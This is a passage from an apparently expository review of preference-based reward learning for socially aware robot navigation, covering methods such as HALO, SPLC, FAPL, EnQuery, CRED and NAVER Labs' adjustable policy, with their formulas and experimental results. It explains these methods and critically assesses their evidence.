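Software then generates 25 possible actions, made up of five speeds and five turning rates, around a reference action. This is normally the driver's own command. If the annotator reports danger, a correction replaces it, usually a slower speed and a sharp turn. Each action gets a score that falls with its distance from the reference:

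score ∝ exp(−|v − v\*|/τᵥ) × exp(−|ω − ω\*|/τ_ω)

where v is speed, ω is turning rate and the asterisks mark the reference. The two τ values set how quickly the score falls, and they depend on the annotator's answers. If the answers favour one direction, that direction gets at least 95% of the total probability for speed or turning. Otherwise the scores are more even. Sorting the 25 actions by score produces a ranking.

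The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to such rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: first the best of all the actions, then the best of those left, and so on. With θ₁ as the reward of the top-ranked action, θ₂ as that of the next and n actions in total,

P(ranking) = exp(θ₁)/(exp(θ₁) + … + exp(θₙ)) × exp(θ₂)/(exp(θ₂) + … + exp(θₙ)) × …

The loss is −ln P(ranking). For three actions with rewards of 1.2, 0.2 and −0.8, ranked in that order, the first choice has a probability of 67% and the second 73%. The whole ranking has a probability of 49% and a loss of 0.72. With two actions, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. One ranking of 25 actions replaces 300 separate comparisons. (HALO also uses three smaller loss terms, one of which encourages different rewards for clearly different actions.)

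This procedure infers a reward from demonstrations, judgements about feasibility and the researchers' assumptions, without anyone comparing two trajectories. The driver supplies the reference, the annotator mostly judges what is possible, and the researchers rank actions with a formula. They treat an action closer to the reference as better, which is another way of imitating the driver. None of the questions is about whether a pedestrian would be comfortable.

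Seneviratne and colleagues added terms for reaching the goal and trained policies with offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded drives instead of new practice. They then ran a wheeled robot ten times in each of three places. A run succeeded if the robot reached its goal without a collision.

| Method | Outdoor crossing | Low light | Hallway with glass walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALO reward, offline training (IQL) | 80% | 90% | 80% |
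| Handcrafted reward, same training | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Conventional planner with laser sensor | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Conventional planner with HALO reward | 70% | 70% | 40% |

HALO's clearest advantage over the conventional planner was in the hallway, where the laser sensor could not detect the glass. In the other two places, the planner did as well or slightly better. The HALO reward did much worse with a different training algorithm, TD3-BC, which succeeded in 10%, 70% and 10% of runs, so the results depend on the training algorithm as well as the reward. Seneviratne and colleagues report that the robot sometimes avoided an obstacle and then turned back into it once the obstacle was out of view. They measured how closely the robot's paths matched a human driver's, but they didn't ask pedestrians for ratings.

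The same group later collected real comparisons. For *CHOP* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2026), eight annotators saw camera images from SCAND with two possible paths drawn on them and chose the safer or more appropriate one. Each scene had four paths: the driver's own, two rotated versions and one based on the side the annotator thought the robot should favour. This produced more than 1.1 million comparisons. Annotators agreed with each other 79% of the time, and a Bradley-Terry reward network predicted 83% of choices in drives it had not seen. (The data exclude pairs that annotators called equally good or both bad, which would have been harder to predict.)

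Seneviratne and colleagues used these choices to adjust three existing navigation policies and tested them on a four-legged robot. Copying the driver's paths succeeded in 20% of 45 runs, compared with 49% for copying the paths annotators liked best and 56% for training on the inferred reward. The largest gain came from replacing the driver's path with one that annotators preferred. Training on the reward succeeded in three more runs than copying the preferred paths, which is too small a difference to be sure it is better, though it also did better in tests on recorded drives. As with HALO, the annotators saw the scene through the robot's camera, so their choices may differ from those of the people the robot passes.

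### SPLC: preferences without people

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SPLC*, removed the annotators altogether. Their software takes two segments of a simulated drive, each 15 time steps long, and labels one as better by checking written criteria in order:

1. If only one segment has a collision, the other wins.
2. Otherwise, the segment in which the robot gets closer to its goal wins.
3. The share of time the robot spends in pedestrians' danger zones shifts the label slightly.

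The labels are probabilities instead of plain choices. A segment that wins on collisions gets 0.9, and one that wins on progress gets 0.7 − α, where

α = 0.1 × tanh(difference in risk)

The difference is divided by the range of risk in the dataset, so it cannot exceed 1, and α cannot exceed about 0.08. A network then learns from 2,000 labelled pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. Because that loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the label, each label implies a particular gap between the two segments' scores:

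| Winning segment | Label | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|
| Has no collision, while the other does | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| Makes more progress at equal risk | 0.70 | 0.8 |
| Makes more progress but takes far more risk | 0.62 | 0.5 |

These gaps are handcrafted values in another form. The last row also shows that personal space has little influence. Risk decides the winner only if both robots make exactly the same progress, so a robot that makes a centimetre more progress towards its goal wins even if it spends the whole segment in someone's danger zone and the other robot never enters one.

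Chen, Fu and colleagues argue that human annotators' subjectivity biases the reward, whereas written criteria can capture broad social norms. The criteria are consistent and need no annotators, but they contain no information about what any particular person likes, and nobody checked them against people's choices. "Preference" here refers to the format of the data, which consists of pairs of trajectories with a winner in each. The inferred reward reflects its designers' priorities, and the criteria leave out subtler norms, such as not cutting through a conversation.

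The researchers tested SPLC in 500 simulated cases with six pedestrians, using three algorithms for offline training. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal.

| Training algorithm | Handcrafted reward | Reward from human-labelled comparisons | SPLC reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 93.4% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| CQL | 36.4% | 82.6% | 95.4% |
| TD3BC | 82.4% | 62.2% | 90.6% |

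With IQL, SPLC leads the other two rewards by only six or seven cases out of 500, which could be chance. Its much larger leads with CQL and TD3BC suggest that its reward is easier to learn from, but they don't show that it is more sociable. The study measured success, collisions, timeouts and travel time, which are close to the first two labelling criteria, so a reward built from those criteria had an advantage over one built from human choices. A physical robot also reached its goal past five pedestrians, but this demonstration included no comparison or ratings.

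### Do people choose by adding up rewards?

The Bradley-Terry formula, as used here, assumes that people judge a segment by the sum of the rewards within it. Knox and colleagues give a counterexample. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. Another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Only the second clip includes a penalty, for the scrape, so the model predicts that people will prefer the first, although most would probably prefer the second.

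Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. If actions have certain results,

regret = V(start) − (summed reward + V(end))

where V is the most reward obtainable from a given situation onwards. The first car has high regret because its final situation is so bad. In a simple grid world, this model predicted real people's choices better than summed rewards did, and it led to policies that fitted their interests better. It does assume that people can recognise the best behaviour, which may be hard with an unfamiliar robot. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise in which people extrapolate from the end of a clip without fully understanding the environment.

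The two models make identical predictions for complete trips that have the same starting point and deterministic outcomes. Researchers can therefore avoid much of the problem by showing entire encounters. A clip that ends while the robot is still heading for someone's legs has the same problem as the car clip.

People may also care about things the supposed true reward leaves out. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots. In some pairs, most volunteers preferred the robot with the lower true reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect.

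Uncertainty raises a further difficulty. The same command can lead to a smooth pass or a collision, depending on what a pedestrian does next. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, simulated 50 outcomes for each of seven actions, such as stopping or turning left, in corridors, doorways and other settings. They described each outcome by five features and gave their simulated users these weights:

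| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Smallest distance to a pedestrian | 0.10 |
| How far pedestrians deviate because of the robot | −0.20 |
| Progress towards the goal | 0.30 |
| Smoothness of the path | 0.05 |
| Number of collisions | −0.25 |

Some of these users chose by expected utility, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Others followed cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people give too much weight to rare extreme outcomes and feel losses more strongly than gains. In the milder of two versions, a loss counts about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. A probability p gets the weight

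w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

With values of γ between 0.61 and 0.69, a worst outcome that occurs once in 50 simulations gets a weight of 8 to 10% instead of 2%.

An algorithm that assumes expected utility can account for such a user's caution only by changing the reward, for example by making collisions four or five times as bad. That penalty works when collisions are rare but is far too large when they are likely, because the same user gives a probability of 50% a weight of about 45%.

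Tung and colleagues trained one learner that assumed expected utility and another that also estimated the distortions. They measured how much value, by the user's own standard, each learner lost when choosing actions in new scenes. The learner that assumed expected utility did better with users who followed expected utility, because the other learner had to estimate unnecessary parameters. With risk-sensitive users, the learner that modelled distortions did substantially better, and its losses kept falling as it received more comparisons.

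The experiment had no human participants, so it shows how badly a wrong model of choice can affect the results but not which model fits people who watch robots. Testing which model fits would also require a different kind of comparison, because a person who watches one clip of each action sees only one outcome for each and doesn't learn how often the robot would have hit someone.

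## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

Each comparison is easy to make, but a reward network may need more than a thousand of them, and people get tired. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) asked 12 people to compare 36 pairs of videos in which a robot arm put cans into bins. They took 15 minutes on average, or about 26 seconds per pair. In interviews afterwards, participants described trouble staying focused, and Lyu and colleagues concluded that fatigue can make answers worse when there are many pairs. At that pace, one person would need almost 11 hours to make the 1,500 comparisons behind FAPL, the method Wang's group proposed as an alternative to the handcrafted reward.

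Navigation videos are no quicker to compare. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (De Heuvel, Marta and colleagues, 2025), 31 people each gave 75 answers in sessions of about an hour, which also included questionnaires. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the order of the questions can affect the answers. Comparisons may also be no less mentally tiring than demonstrations. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), people rated comparisons far less physically demanding than guiding a robot arm by hand (3.8 against 31.7 points), but the rest of the workload did not clearly differ.

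Researchers therefore try to learn more from each answer. In active query selection, the learning algorithm chooses the next pair of trajectories by estimating how informative the person's choice between them would be.

### Which answers are worth having

If the reward network predicts with 99% probability that a rater will choose trajectory A, the answer will probably teach it very little. A simple rule is to ask about pairs for which the predicted probability p is close to 50%. Entropy measures this uncertainty:

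H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 bit at 50% and only 0.08 bits at 99%.

But the network may predict 50% because it doesn't yet know what the rater wants, or because the two trajectories really are equally good. If they are equally good, the rater's choice is a coin toss and teaches it nothing. To separate these cases, an algorithm can keep several reward functions that all fit the answers so far and compare their predictions. Suppose that two reward functions are equally plausible:

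| Pair of trajectories | Function 1 predicts | Function 2 predicts | Average | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar passes, one on each side | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Slow, wide detour or quick, close pass | 95% | 5% | 50% | 0.71 bits |

The information gain is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. It measures how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about which reward function is right. For the detour, it is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71.

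Christiano and colleagues used a rougher version, in which they trained several reward networks and asked about the pairs on which the networks' predictions varied most. They call this a crude approximation, and it made the results worse in some of their tasks.

*S-EPOA* (2024) suggests a reason. If all the networks estimate the true reward with errors of the same size, they disagree most about pairs of trajectories that are almost equally good. An error of half a point doesn't change the ranking of two trajectories worth 5 and 1, but it can reverse the ranking of two worth 3.1 and 3.0. People also find such close pairs the hardest to tell apart. Selecting pairs by disagreement can therefore tire raters with the questions they answer least reliably.

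### FAPL: varied experience before the questions

Wang and colleagues say FAPL was, to their knowledge, the first use of active preference learning in social navigation. It has five steps:

1. **Demonstrations:** The researchers steer a simulated robot to its goal 500 times with a keyboard.
2. **Exploration:** The robot practises for 3,000 simulated runs, with a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.
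3. **Comparisons:** Software cuts the stored trajectories into segments of 35 time steps and selects pairs whose predicted answer has high entropy. A rater picks the better segment or calls a tie, and the reward network learns from the answer with the Bradley-Terry loss.
4. **Relabelling:** Whenever the reward network changes, the software recalculates the reward of all stored experience.
5. **Policy training:** The policy learns from this stored experience and from further practice.

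The exploration reward is

log(1 + average distance to the k most similar situations)

where the distance reflects differences in, for example, the positions of the robot and the people. A situation identical to its k closest matches earns log 1 = 0, and one at an average distance of 3 earns about 1.4. The robot therefore keeps looking for arrangements it hasn't seen.

This step and the relabelling come from *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), which tested them on simulated walking robots and robot arms. An untrained policy moves more or less at random, so a rater can't say much about two clips of it. Exploration gives the rater more varied clips.

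However, an exploring robot has no incentive to be considerate, so its clips will rarely show good behaviour. The demonstrations provide examples of it, which raters can use as a benchmark. Wang and colleagues store the demonstrations without any reward and let the raters judge them like all other trajectories, so a clumsy demonstration can lose a comparison. The maximum-entropy method, by contrast, treats every demonstration as evidence of what the person wants.

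Relabelling is necessary because the training algorithm reuses old experience many times. If an early reward network gave a sudden swerve 0.4 points and the current one gives it −0.7, the policy would keep learning from the 0.4 without relabelling. Recalculating the rewards takes computing time but doesn't require users to answer more questions.

Ten students and professionals in robotics made 1,500 comparisons for FAPL and another 1,500 for APL, a version without the demonstrations and exploration. If they split the work equally, each person made 300 comparisons, several times as many as in Lyu's sessions.

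Wang and colleagues tested the policies in 500 new simulated scenes for each crowd size. The simulated people didn't react to the robot, and the robot could see only the 90 degrees in front of it. Discomfort frequency is the fraction of time the robot spends less than 0.3 m from someone, so 0.018 means 1.8%. SARL is the 2018 system by Chen, Liu and colleagues, trained on the handcrafted reward.

| | SARL | APL | FAPL |
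|---|---|---|---|
| Discomfort frequency, 5 people | 0.137 | 0.029 | 0.018 |
| Discomfort frequency, 10 people | 0.172 | 0.043 | 0.025 |
| Discomfort frequency, 15 people | 0.251 | 0.061 | 0.048 |
| Travel time, 5 people | 27.3 s | 24.2 s | 25.3 s |
| Travel time, 10 people | 32.5 s | 28.7 s | 30.1 s |
| Travel time, 15 people | 38.7 s | 31.9 s | 34.1 s |

FAPL kept its distance from people far better than SARL and also arrived sooner. However, the discomfort measure counts gaps between 0.2 and 0.3 m as uncomfortable, and SARL's handcrafted reward does not penalize them, which puts SARL at a disadvantage.

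APL, which learned from comparisons alone, achieved most of the improvement. FAPL, which adds demonstrations and exploration, reduced discomfort by a further 21 to 42%, but its trips took one to two seconds longer. FAPL also learned faster. It started worse than APL, because its first policy had only learned to explore, but overtook it after about 3,000 of the 10,000 training runs. Since APL lacks both additions, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

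The comparison also can't show how many answers the selection rule saved, because both versions used the rule and Wang and colleagues didn't test a version with randomly chosen pairs. FAPL's rule uses only the entropy of the predicted answer, so it can't distinguish a pair that would reveal the rater's taste from one the rater would answer at random. The method also assumes that the ten raters have the same preferences, since their answers all train one reward network.

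### EnQuery: four ways through the same scene

When a rater compares two segments from different scenes, the obstacles, the goal and the person's position may all differ as well as the robot's behaviour, so it is hard to know which difference the rater responded to. Showing two drives through the same scene would avoid this, but many navigation policies are deterministic and always produce the same trajectory in the same situation.

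De Heuvel, Seiler and Bennewitz (2024), in *EnQuery*, solve this by training four policies to behave differently. All four start as copies of one trained policy and use the same reward. An extra term in the training loss encourages them to give different commands in the same situation:

extra loss for policy i = −κ × (d/8 + 1/4) × Σ (aᵢ − aⱼ)²

Here aᵢ is the command of policy i, the sum runs over the other three policies, d is the distance to the goal in metres and κ sets the strength of the term. Training minimises the loss, so it favours larger differences between the commands. The factor in the first brackets falls from 1 at six metres from the goal to a quarter at the goal, where the robot has less need to wander.

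The term led some policies to drive in loops, which made their paths different, so the researchers penalised robots for crossing their own paths. When κ was too large, the robots often failed to reach their goals. With the chosen value, the four policies succeeded in 91% of runs, compared with 94% for the original.

For each question, the software removes any of the four trajectories that have collisions or loops, then picks two of the rest at random. The answers therefore can't teach the inferred reward that collisions are bad, so the handwritten navigation reward has to penalize them. The final policy trains on a weighted sum of the two rewards. As in FAPL, the software relabels old experience, so adjusting the policy requires no new practice.

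No person answered any questions in this experiment. A program always chose the trajectory that stayed farther from the person at its closest point. The baseline used random pairs of four-second segments from different scenes. De Heuvel and colleagues trained ten policies for each setting:

| Policy | Average closest distance to the person | Reached the goal | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any questions | 1.2 m | 94.0% | 0% |
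| EnQuery, 15 answers | 3.2 m | 89.8% | 6.8% |
| Baseline, 15 answers | 2.5 m | 93.9% | 2.4% |
| EnQuery, 60 answers | 2.1 m | 92.4% | 3.7% |
| Baseline, 60 answers | 2.7 m | 86.8% | 9.6% |

With 15 answers, EnQuery matched its simulated rater's preferences better than the baseline did. With 60, it did worse than the baseline and kept less distance than it had with 15. Similarly, when the researchers tested each reward network on its own kind of pair, EnQuery's network predicted choices more accurately with fewer than about 18 answers, and the baseline's was more accurate with more. EnQuery's network also predicted choices well on the baseline's pairs, but the baseline's network did poorly on EnQuery's.

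EnQuery could therefore suit a user who will answer 15 questions but not 60. However, the main argument for using a single scene is that it should make people's answers more consistent, which can't be tested with a program that never makes a mistake. The program also had only one preference, whereas a person might find a three-metre detour excessive. The later study by de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues tested EnQuery's pairs on real people, but it didn't compare them with pairs from different scenes.

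### CRED: designing the scene as well

Even good trajectories can't reveal a preference in a scene where it doesn't affect which route is best. Suppose a delivery robot's user may only want the shortest route, or may accept a detour to avoid asphalt. If the shortest route is all concrete, it is the best route under both hypotheses. If it were asphalt, the best route would depend on the hypothesis, and one answer from the user could largely show which is right.

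*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) looks for such scenes automatically. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as route length and the distance on each surface. It starts by treating all combinations of weights, up to a maximum overall size, as equally likely, and updates their probabilities after each answer using the Bradley-Terry model.

To choose the next question, CRED draws many sets of weights from those that remain plausible and keeps a few that differ strongly. For each set, it finds the best trajectory under those weights. It then calculates the information gain for every pair of these trajectories and keeps the pair with the highest gain. An outer search repeats this in different imagined scenes, for instance with other surfaces on some streets. This search estimates how informative untried scenes would be and next tries one where the estimate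 is high or very uncertain. The rater sees the best pair from the best scene found.

Tung and colleagues simulated ten users with different weights and measured the correlation between true and inferred rewards, where 1 is a perfect match. CRED reached 0.91 in the delivery task after around 16 questions, and 0.98 in a task where a robot arm carried coffee across a table. Removing either the scene design or the search over rival weights slowed learning or lowered accuracy. However, a simpler method that used random routes through random scenes was competitive in the delivery task. Those routes were more varied because they didn't have to reach the goal.

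The researchers then tested three methods with 25 people, who made six comparisons per task. The methods were CRED, the random routes, and one that keeps the scene fixed and generates routes from the current best estimate of the weights, with some random moves. Participants saw the routes as arrows over a picture of the scene. The table shows medians.

| Method | Correlation, delivery task | Correlation, coffee task | "Easy to choose" (1–7) |
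|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.78 | 0.97 | 6.0 |
| Random routes and scenes | 0.57 | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| Current best guess, fixed scene | 0.38 | 0.51 | 5.0 |

CRED did better on every measure, although its lead over the random method in the coffee task was not statistically significant. Participants also reported lower mental workload with CRED. These results are encouraging given that six choices between two options carry at most six bits of information, enough to distinguish 64 possibilities.

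But Tung and colleagues told the participants to avoid asphalt roads and mentioned that grass might use more energy, because they needed a known reward to score the answers against. The study therefore measures how well each method recovers a reward that people were asked to express, not whether people have stable preferences of their own that a few weights can describe.

The instructions also left the exact trade-offs open. Under the weights the researchers counted as correct, 100 m of asphalt is as bad as about 545 m of paved road. A participant who would accept a paved detour at most twice as long could follow the instructions sensibly and still lower the score.

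None of the routes involved passing a person, so CRED has not yet been shown to work for social navigation in the narrower sense. Applying it there would require a list of features that describe comfort, and such lists tend to leave things out. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025), an earlier version, states the assumptions that the robot knows the features and that the user's true reward carries over to new environments. A rater who minds grass only when it is wet would violate them. CRED also needs fewer answers but more computing time, since every question requires a search over scenes and, within each scene, over trajectories.

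### Telling the rater what to look at

Merker and colleagues reduce the number of answers needed by directing the rater's attention. Their method begins with demonstrations and checks which features the demonstrator controlled carefully. Someone guiding a robot arm that holds a mug of coffee may steer well clear of a laptop but pay little attention to the distance from a person. The algorithm keeps what it inferred about the laptop, discards its estimate for the person and selects pairs to compare by information gain. Most questions then concern the distance to the person, because most of the remaining uncertainty is there. The rater sees a short message naming the feature to focus on.

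Twelve people tried this with a simulated arm, making ten comparisons for each of two tasks. As in the CRED study, the researchers told participants what the robot should do. Discarding the unreliable estimates and showing the message each brought the inferred reward closer to the intended one, and doing both helped more than the sum of their separate effects. The message made the questions easier to answer, but participants didn't clearly prefer it, and one "liked balancing" the features without help.

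That participant had a point. The algorithm assumes that a rater who has read the message ignores everything else, so it can't learn from the answers how much the neglected feature should count relative to the others. In simulations with one neglected feature, the message helped at first, but the inferred reward then got worse with more answers. A rater told to watch only how closely a robot passes people might keep choosing the wider detour and never show how much delay is too much. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the rater's attention again as the uncertainty shrinks, but they haven't yet tested when to do so.

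## Training a policy that can be adjusted to each user

A reward inferred from comparisons is rarely enough to train a robot. As in EnQuery, engineers combine it with a handwritten task reward for reaching the goal safely, and must decide how much weight to give each.

### Adding the inferred reward to the task reward

The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

r = λ × inferred reward + (1 − λ) × task reward

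De Heuvel and colleagues used this formula in the study in which 31 people gave 75 answers each. They set λ to 0.2 and trained three policies, one for each kind of display on which people had watched the robot. The inferred reward lies between −1 and 1 at every time step. The task reward lies between −10 and 20, and single events such as a collision or an arrival produce the extremes. Suppose that a collision costs the full 10 and an arrival earns the full 20:

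| | Before weighting | After weighting | Total for a trip of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest inferred reward | 1 per step | 0.2 per step | 10 |
| Collision | −10 once | −8 once | −8 |
| Arrival at the goal | 20 once | 16 once | 16 |

Trips took about 50 steps on average. A robot that collected the highest inferred reward for 50 steps and then hit someone would still finish with 2 points, so the collision penalty alone isn't enough to make safety the priority. Ending the trip after a collision is a stronger deterrent, because the robot also misses the 16 points for arriving.

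Even so, the policy can profit from taking risks. If a route that people like earns 5 points more than a plain one, and a collision costs 24 points in total, the popular route scores better as long as it adds less than 5/24, or about 21 percentage points, to the risk of a collision. (This ignores discounting and the smaller terms of the task reward.)

This danger did not appear in 1,000 simulated trips per policy. The three policies with an inferred reward collided in 4.9 to 5.8% of trips and the policy without one in 5.2%, and differences that small could be due to chance. But de Heuvel and colleagues chose λ by experiment to keep training stable, and did not work out how large the collision penalty should be. Over a trip of 200 steps, the highest inferred reward would total 40 points, while the collision penalty would still be 8.

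Raising the penalty makes such trades less likely. In *Towards Adaptive Interaction Strategies for Human Companion Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot that follows its user loses 200 points for a collision and earns at most 50 for staying close, which is meant to give safety strict priority. However, if the robot earns the full 50 at every step, it gains 250 points in five steps, more than it loses in a collision. The influence of each reward therefore depends on how often the robot receives it as well as on its size.

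### The task first, then the preference

Marta, Holk and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human Preferences with Baseline Objectives in Reinforcement Learning*, first train a policy on baseline objectives that engineers wrote. Then they ask people to compare pairs of trajectories and train a reward estimator on the answers. The baseline narrows the range of policies worth considering, so people answer questions only where their input matters most. Finally, they search the Pareto-optimal policies for the behaviour people prefer.

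A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Suppose that four policies for passing someone in a corridor have these scores:

| Policy | Task score | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| Straight past | 10 | 2 |
| Slight curve | 9 | 7 |
| Late swerve | 8 | 4 |
| Wide curve | 5 | 9 |

The slight curve beats the late swerve on both objectives, so nobody has a reason to choose the swerve. The other three are Pareto-optimal and make up the Pareto front. Marta and colleagues used answers from real people to train a policy of this kind for social navigation. In a later doctoral thesis, *Towards safe, aligned, and efficient reinforcement learning from human feedback* (2025), Marta argues that a single-valued reward cannot capture most human goals, and that most robot tasks already have a baseline goal, such as reaching a waypoint.

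The Pareto front rules out bad options, but someone still has to choose among the rest by deciding how much task performance to give up for a preference. For example, the front includes the wide curve, which gives up half the task score for a little more comfort.

Some requirements should not be given up for any gain elsewhere. In *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, Jia and How (2026) give the example of a delivery robot that should stay off lawns unless the only alternative is a kerb it cannot climb. With a weighted sum of penalties, enough lawn always outweighs a kerb. If one kerb counts as much as 20 m of lawn, the robot correctly crosses 12 m of lawn to avoid a kerb, but if avoiding the kerb means crossing 30 m of lawn, the same weights send it into the kerb.

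Jia and How replace the weights with a strict order of priority. Their method works on diffusion policies and similar networks, which start with random noise and refine it step by step into a path. The network itself stays unchanged. Between refinement steps, software shifts the path to reduce the preference cost f (lawn), but corrects the shift if it would raise the more important cost g (kerbs). It moves the path against the direction

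∇f + m∇g, with m = max(0, (φ − ∇f·∇g)/‖∇g‖²)

where ∇f and ∇g point in the directions in which each cost rises fastest, and φ is the rate at which the kerb cost has to fall. Take a path with two adjustable numbers, ∇f = (1, 0), ∇g = (−1, 1) and φ = 0, so that the kerb cost only has to stay level. Reducing the lawn cost alone would raise the kerb cost. The formula gives m = 0.5 and a direction of (0.5, 0.5), which reduces the lawn cost half as fast and leaves the kerb cost unchanged, at least for small steps.

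From several candidate paths, the software keeps those whose kerb cost is within a small tolerance of the lowest. Of these, it keeps the paths that cross the least lawn, and then the ones that make the most progress. In a simulated town with 60 deliveries, paths chosen this way matched the preferences substantially better than paths chosen with tuned weighted sums. On one delivery, the distance driven on grass fell from 28.3 m to zero.

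Both of these costs concern the ground, and a strict priority order suits them better than it would suit people's comfort. If speed ranked above distance to people, the robot would accept any amount of discomfort in exchange for a speed gain larger than the tolerance.

Freezing a diffusion policy can also preserve a robot's basic skills while it learns local rules. In *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering*, Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026) first trained a diffusion policy on successful drives by three different policies, so that it could produce several good ways through a crowd. They then froze it and trained a second network that only picks the noise from which the frozen policy starts. Different noise can lead the robot past people on the left or the right, but most of what the frozen policy can produce is competent driving.

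With this method, a simulated robot learned to keep left, keep right or stay within a marked area. During training, its success rate dropped slightly for keeping left and hardly at all for the other two rules. Two of three rival methods got considerably worse, at least for a time. The reward did little to protect the success rate, since the penalty for breaking a rule was 0.25 points, the same as for a collision. But each rule took 5,000 practice runs to learn, which is far too slow for preferences that change from day to day, such as when a user is in a hurry.

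### One policy for many users

Different users and places need different trade-offs between speed and distance. *Fast Adaptation of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Navigation Skills to Human Preference* (Choi, Dance and colleagues, 2020) compares a hospital ward, where a robot must not frighten patients, with a warehouse, where speed can matter most.

A single fixed reward applies the same trade-off to every user. Suppose six of ten users want a wide detour and four want a quick, close pass. A Bradley-Terry network trained on all their answers scores the detour ln(6/4), or about 0.4 points, higher than the close pass. A policy that maximises this reward always takes the detour, even for the four users who prefer the close pass. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites a proof that a pooled reward like this can even violate a preference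 that all annotators share.

Training a separate policy for each user avoids pooling, but the Bonn method based on drawn paths needed four million simulated steps for each user and environment. Training would also have to start again whenever a user's preferences changed.

Multi-objective reinforcement learning offers a way out. It keeps the objectives apart in a reward vector, with one number each for, say, speed and distance to people. The preference weights turn this vector into a single reward,

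R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

and the policy receives the same weights as an extra input, next to its sensor data. During training, the weights change at random from one practice run to the next, so the network learns how good behaviour depends on them. Afterwards, a new set of weights changes the robot's behaviour immediately, without any retraining.

### NAVER Labs: seven settings and 100 comparisons

Choi and colleagues, at the Korean company NAVER Labs and its European branch, built an early system of this kind. Their policy takes seven numbers as input. The last column of the table shows the setting their method found for a drink-delivery robot in a café.

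| Setting | Range in training | Café robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a collision or emergency stop | −1 to 0 | −0.91 |
| Shortest acceptable time to collision with others | 0 to 4 s | 3.53 s |
| Reward for going below that time | −1 to 0 | −0.99 |
| Top speed | 0.33 to 1.2 m/s | 1.04 m/s |
| Acceleration | 0.5 to 2 m/s² | 0.45 m/s² |
| Top turning speed | 0.33 to 1.2 rad/s | 0.38 rad/s |
| Turning acceleration | 0.25π to π rad/s² | 0.97π rad/s² |

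(The café robot's acceleration lies just outside the stated range, perhaps because of a misprint.)

The first three settings define parts of the reward. The other four limit how the robot can move, although the top speed also scales the reward for progress along the route. The settings therefore control more than preference weights. Choi and colleagues also made the robot stop whenever the estimated time to a collision falls below one second, whatever the settings.

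Ten simulated robots trained by driving through the same maze. Each received random settings at the start of every practice run, so a cautious robot might meet a fast and careless one. The simulation included no people, so the policy learned to treat others in its way as robots like itself.

Choi and colleagues tested whether one adjustable policy does worse at each setting than a policy trained for that setting alone. They trained nine policies with fixed settings and compared each with the adjustable policy in three simulated environments. The adjustable policy collected more reward in 12 of the 27 comparisons, six of them in the most structured environment. It therefore did about as well as the fixed policies, although it had only as much training as each of them.

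To find the right seven numbers, Choi and colleagues learn a utility function that gives each setting of them a single score. People watch the robot drive with two different settings and choose the better drive. The researchers fit the function to these choices with the Bradley-Terry model. This function has only seven inputs, so it needs far fewer comparisons than Christiano's reward network, which has to score every situation and action.

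The utility function is a Bayesian neural network, in which each parameter is a probability distribution instead of a fixed number. Each calculation draws new parameter values, so the same setting gets a slightly different score each time. Fifty calculations give an average score μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures the network's uncertainty. The search favours settings with a high μ + σ. For example, a setting with μ = 0.7 and σ = 0.6 has a sum of 1.3, so it ranks above a well-tested setting with μ = 1.0 and σ = 0.1, which has a sum of 1.1.

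After a first round with ten random settings, the search repeats these steps:

1. Draw 3,500 random settings and keep the ten with the highest μ + σ.
2. Let the simulated robot drive with them and add the drives to those already collected.
3. Form ten pairs, each with one setting from the ten highest averages and one from the ten highest values of μ + σ.
4. Ask people to choose the better drive in each pair and retrain the network on all the answers.

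After ten rounds, which produce 100 answers, Choi and colleagues' method chooses the setting with the highest average score. Because the goal is only to find the best setting, the method asks few questions to determine exactly how bad the poor ones are. CRED instead picks questions that reveal as much as possible about a user's weights.

Five NAVER employees and colleagues gave the 100 answers, two per person in each round. They had agreed beforehand that a café robot should move at about walking speed, rarely change direction and keep enough distance from people. The resulting setting fits that description, with a top speed of about 1 m/s, slow turns and a heavy penalty for coming within 3.5 seconds of a collision. In later tests, the five also preferred it to random settings.

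The policy could be adjusted to each user, but the study found only one setting, for a group that had discussed its wishes first. Finding a setting for each user would take 100 answers per person. Each answer compares two simulated drives of 75 seconds, so watching them all one after another at normal speed would take more than four hours.

*PTDRLHF* (2025) instead applies human feedback to a conventional navigation program. A learned policy switches between preset sets of parameters as the robot's surroundings change. In simulation, adding the feedback increased the robot's clearance from people and obstacles by 20% and made it only slightly slower.

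### A demonstration as one of several objectives

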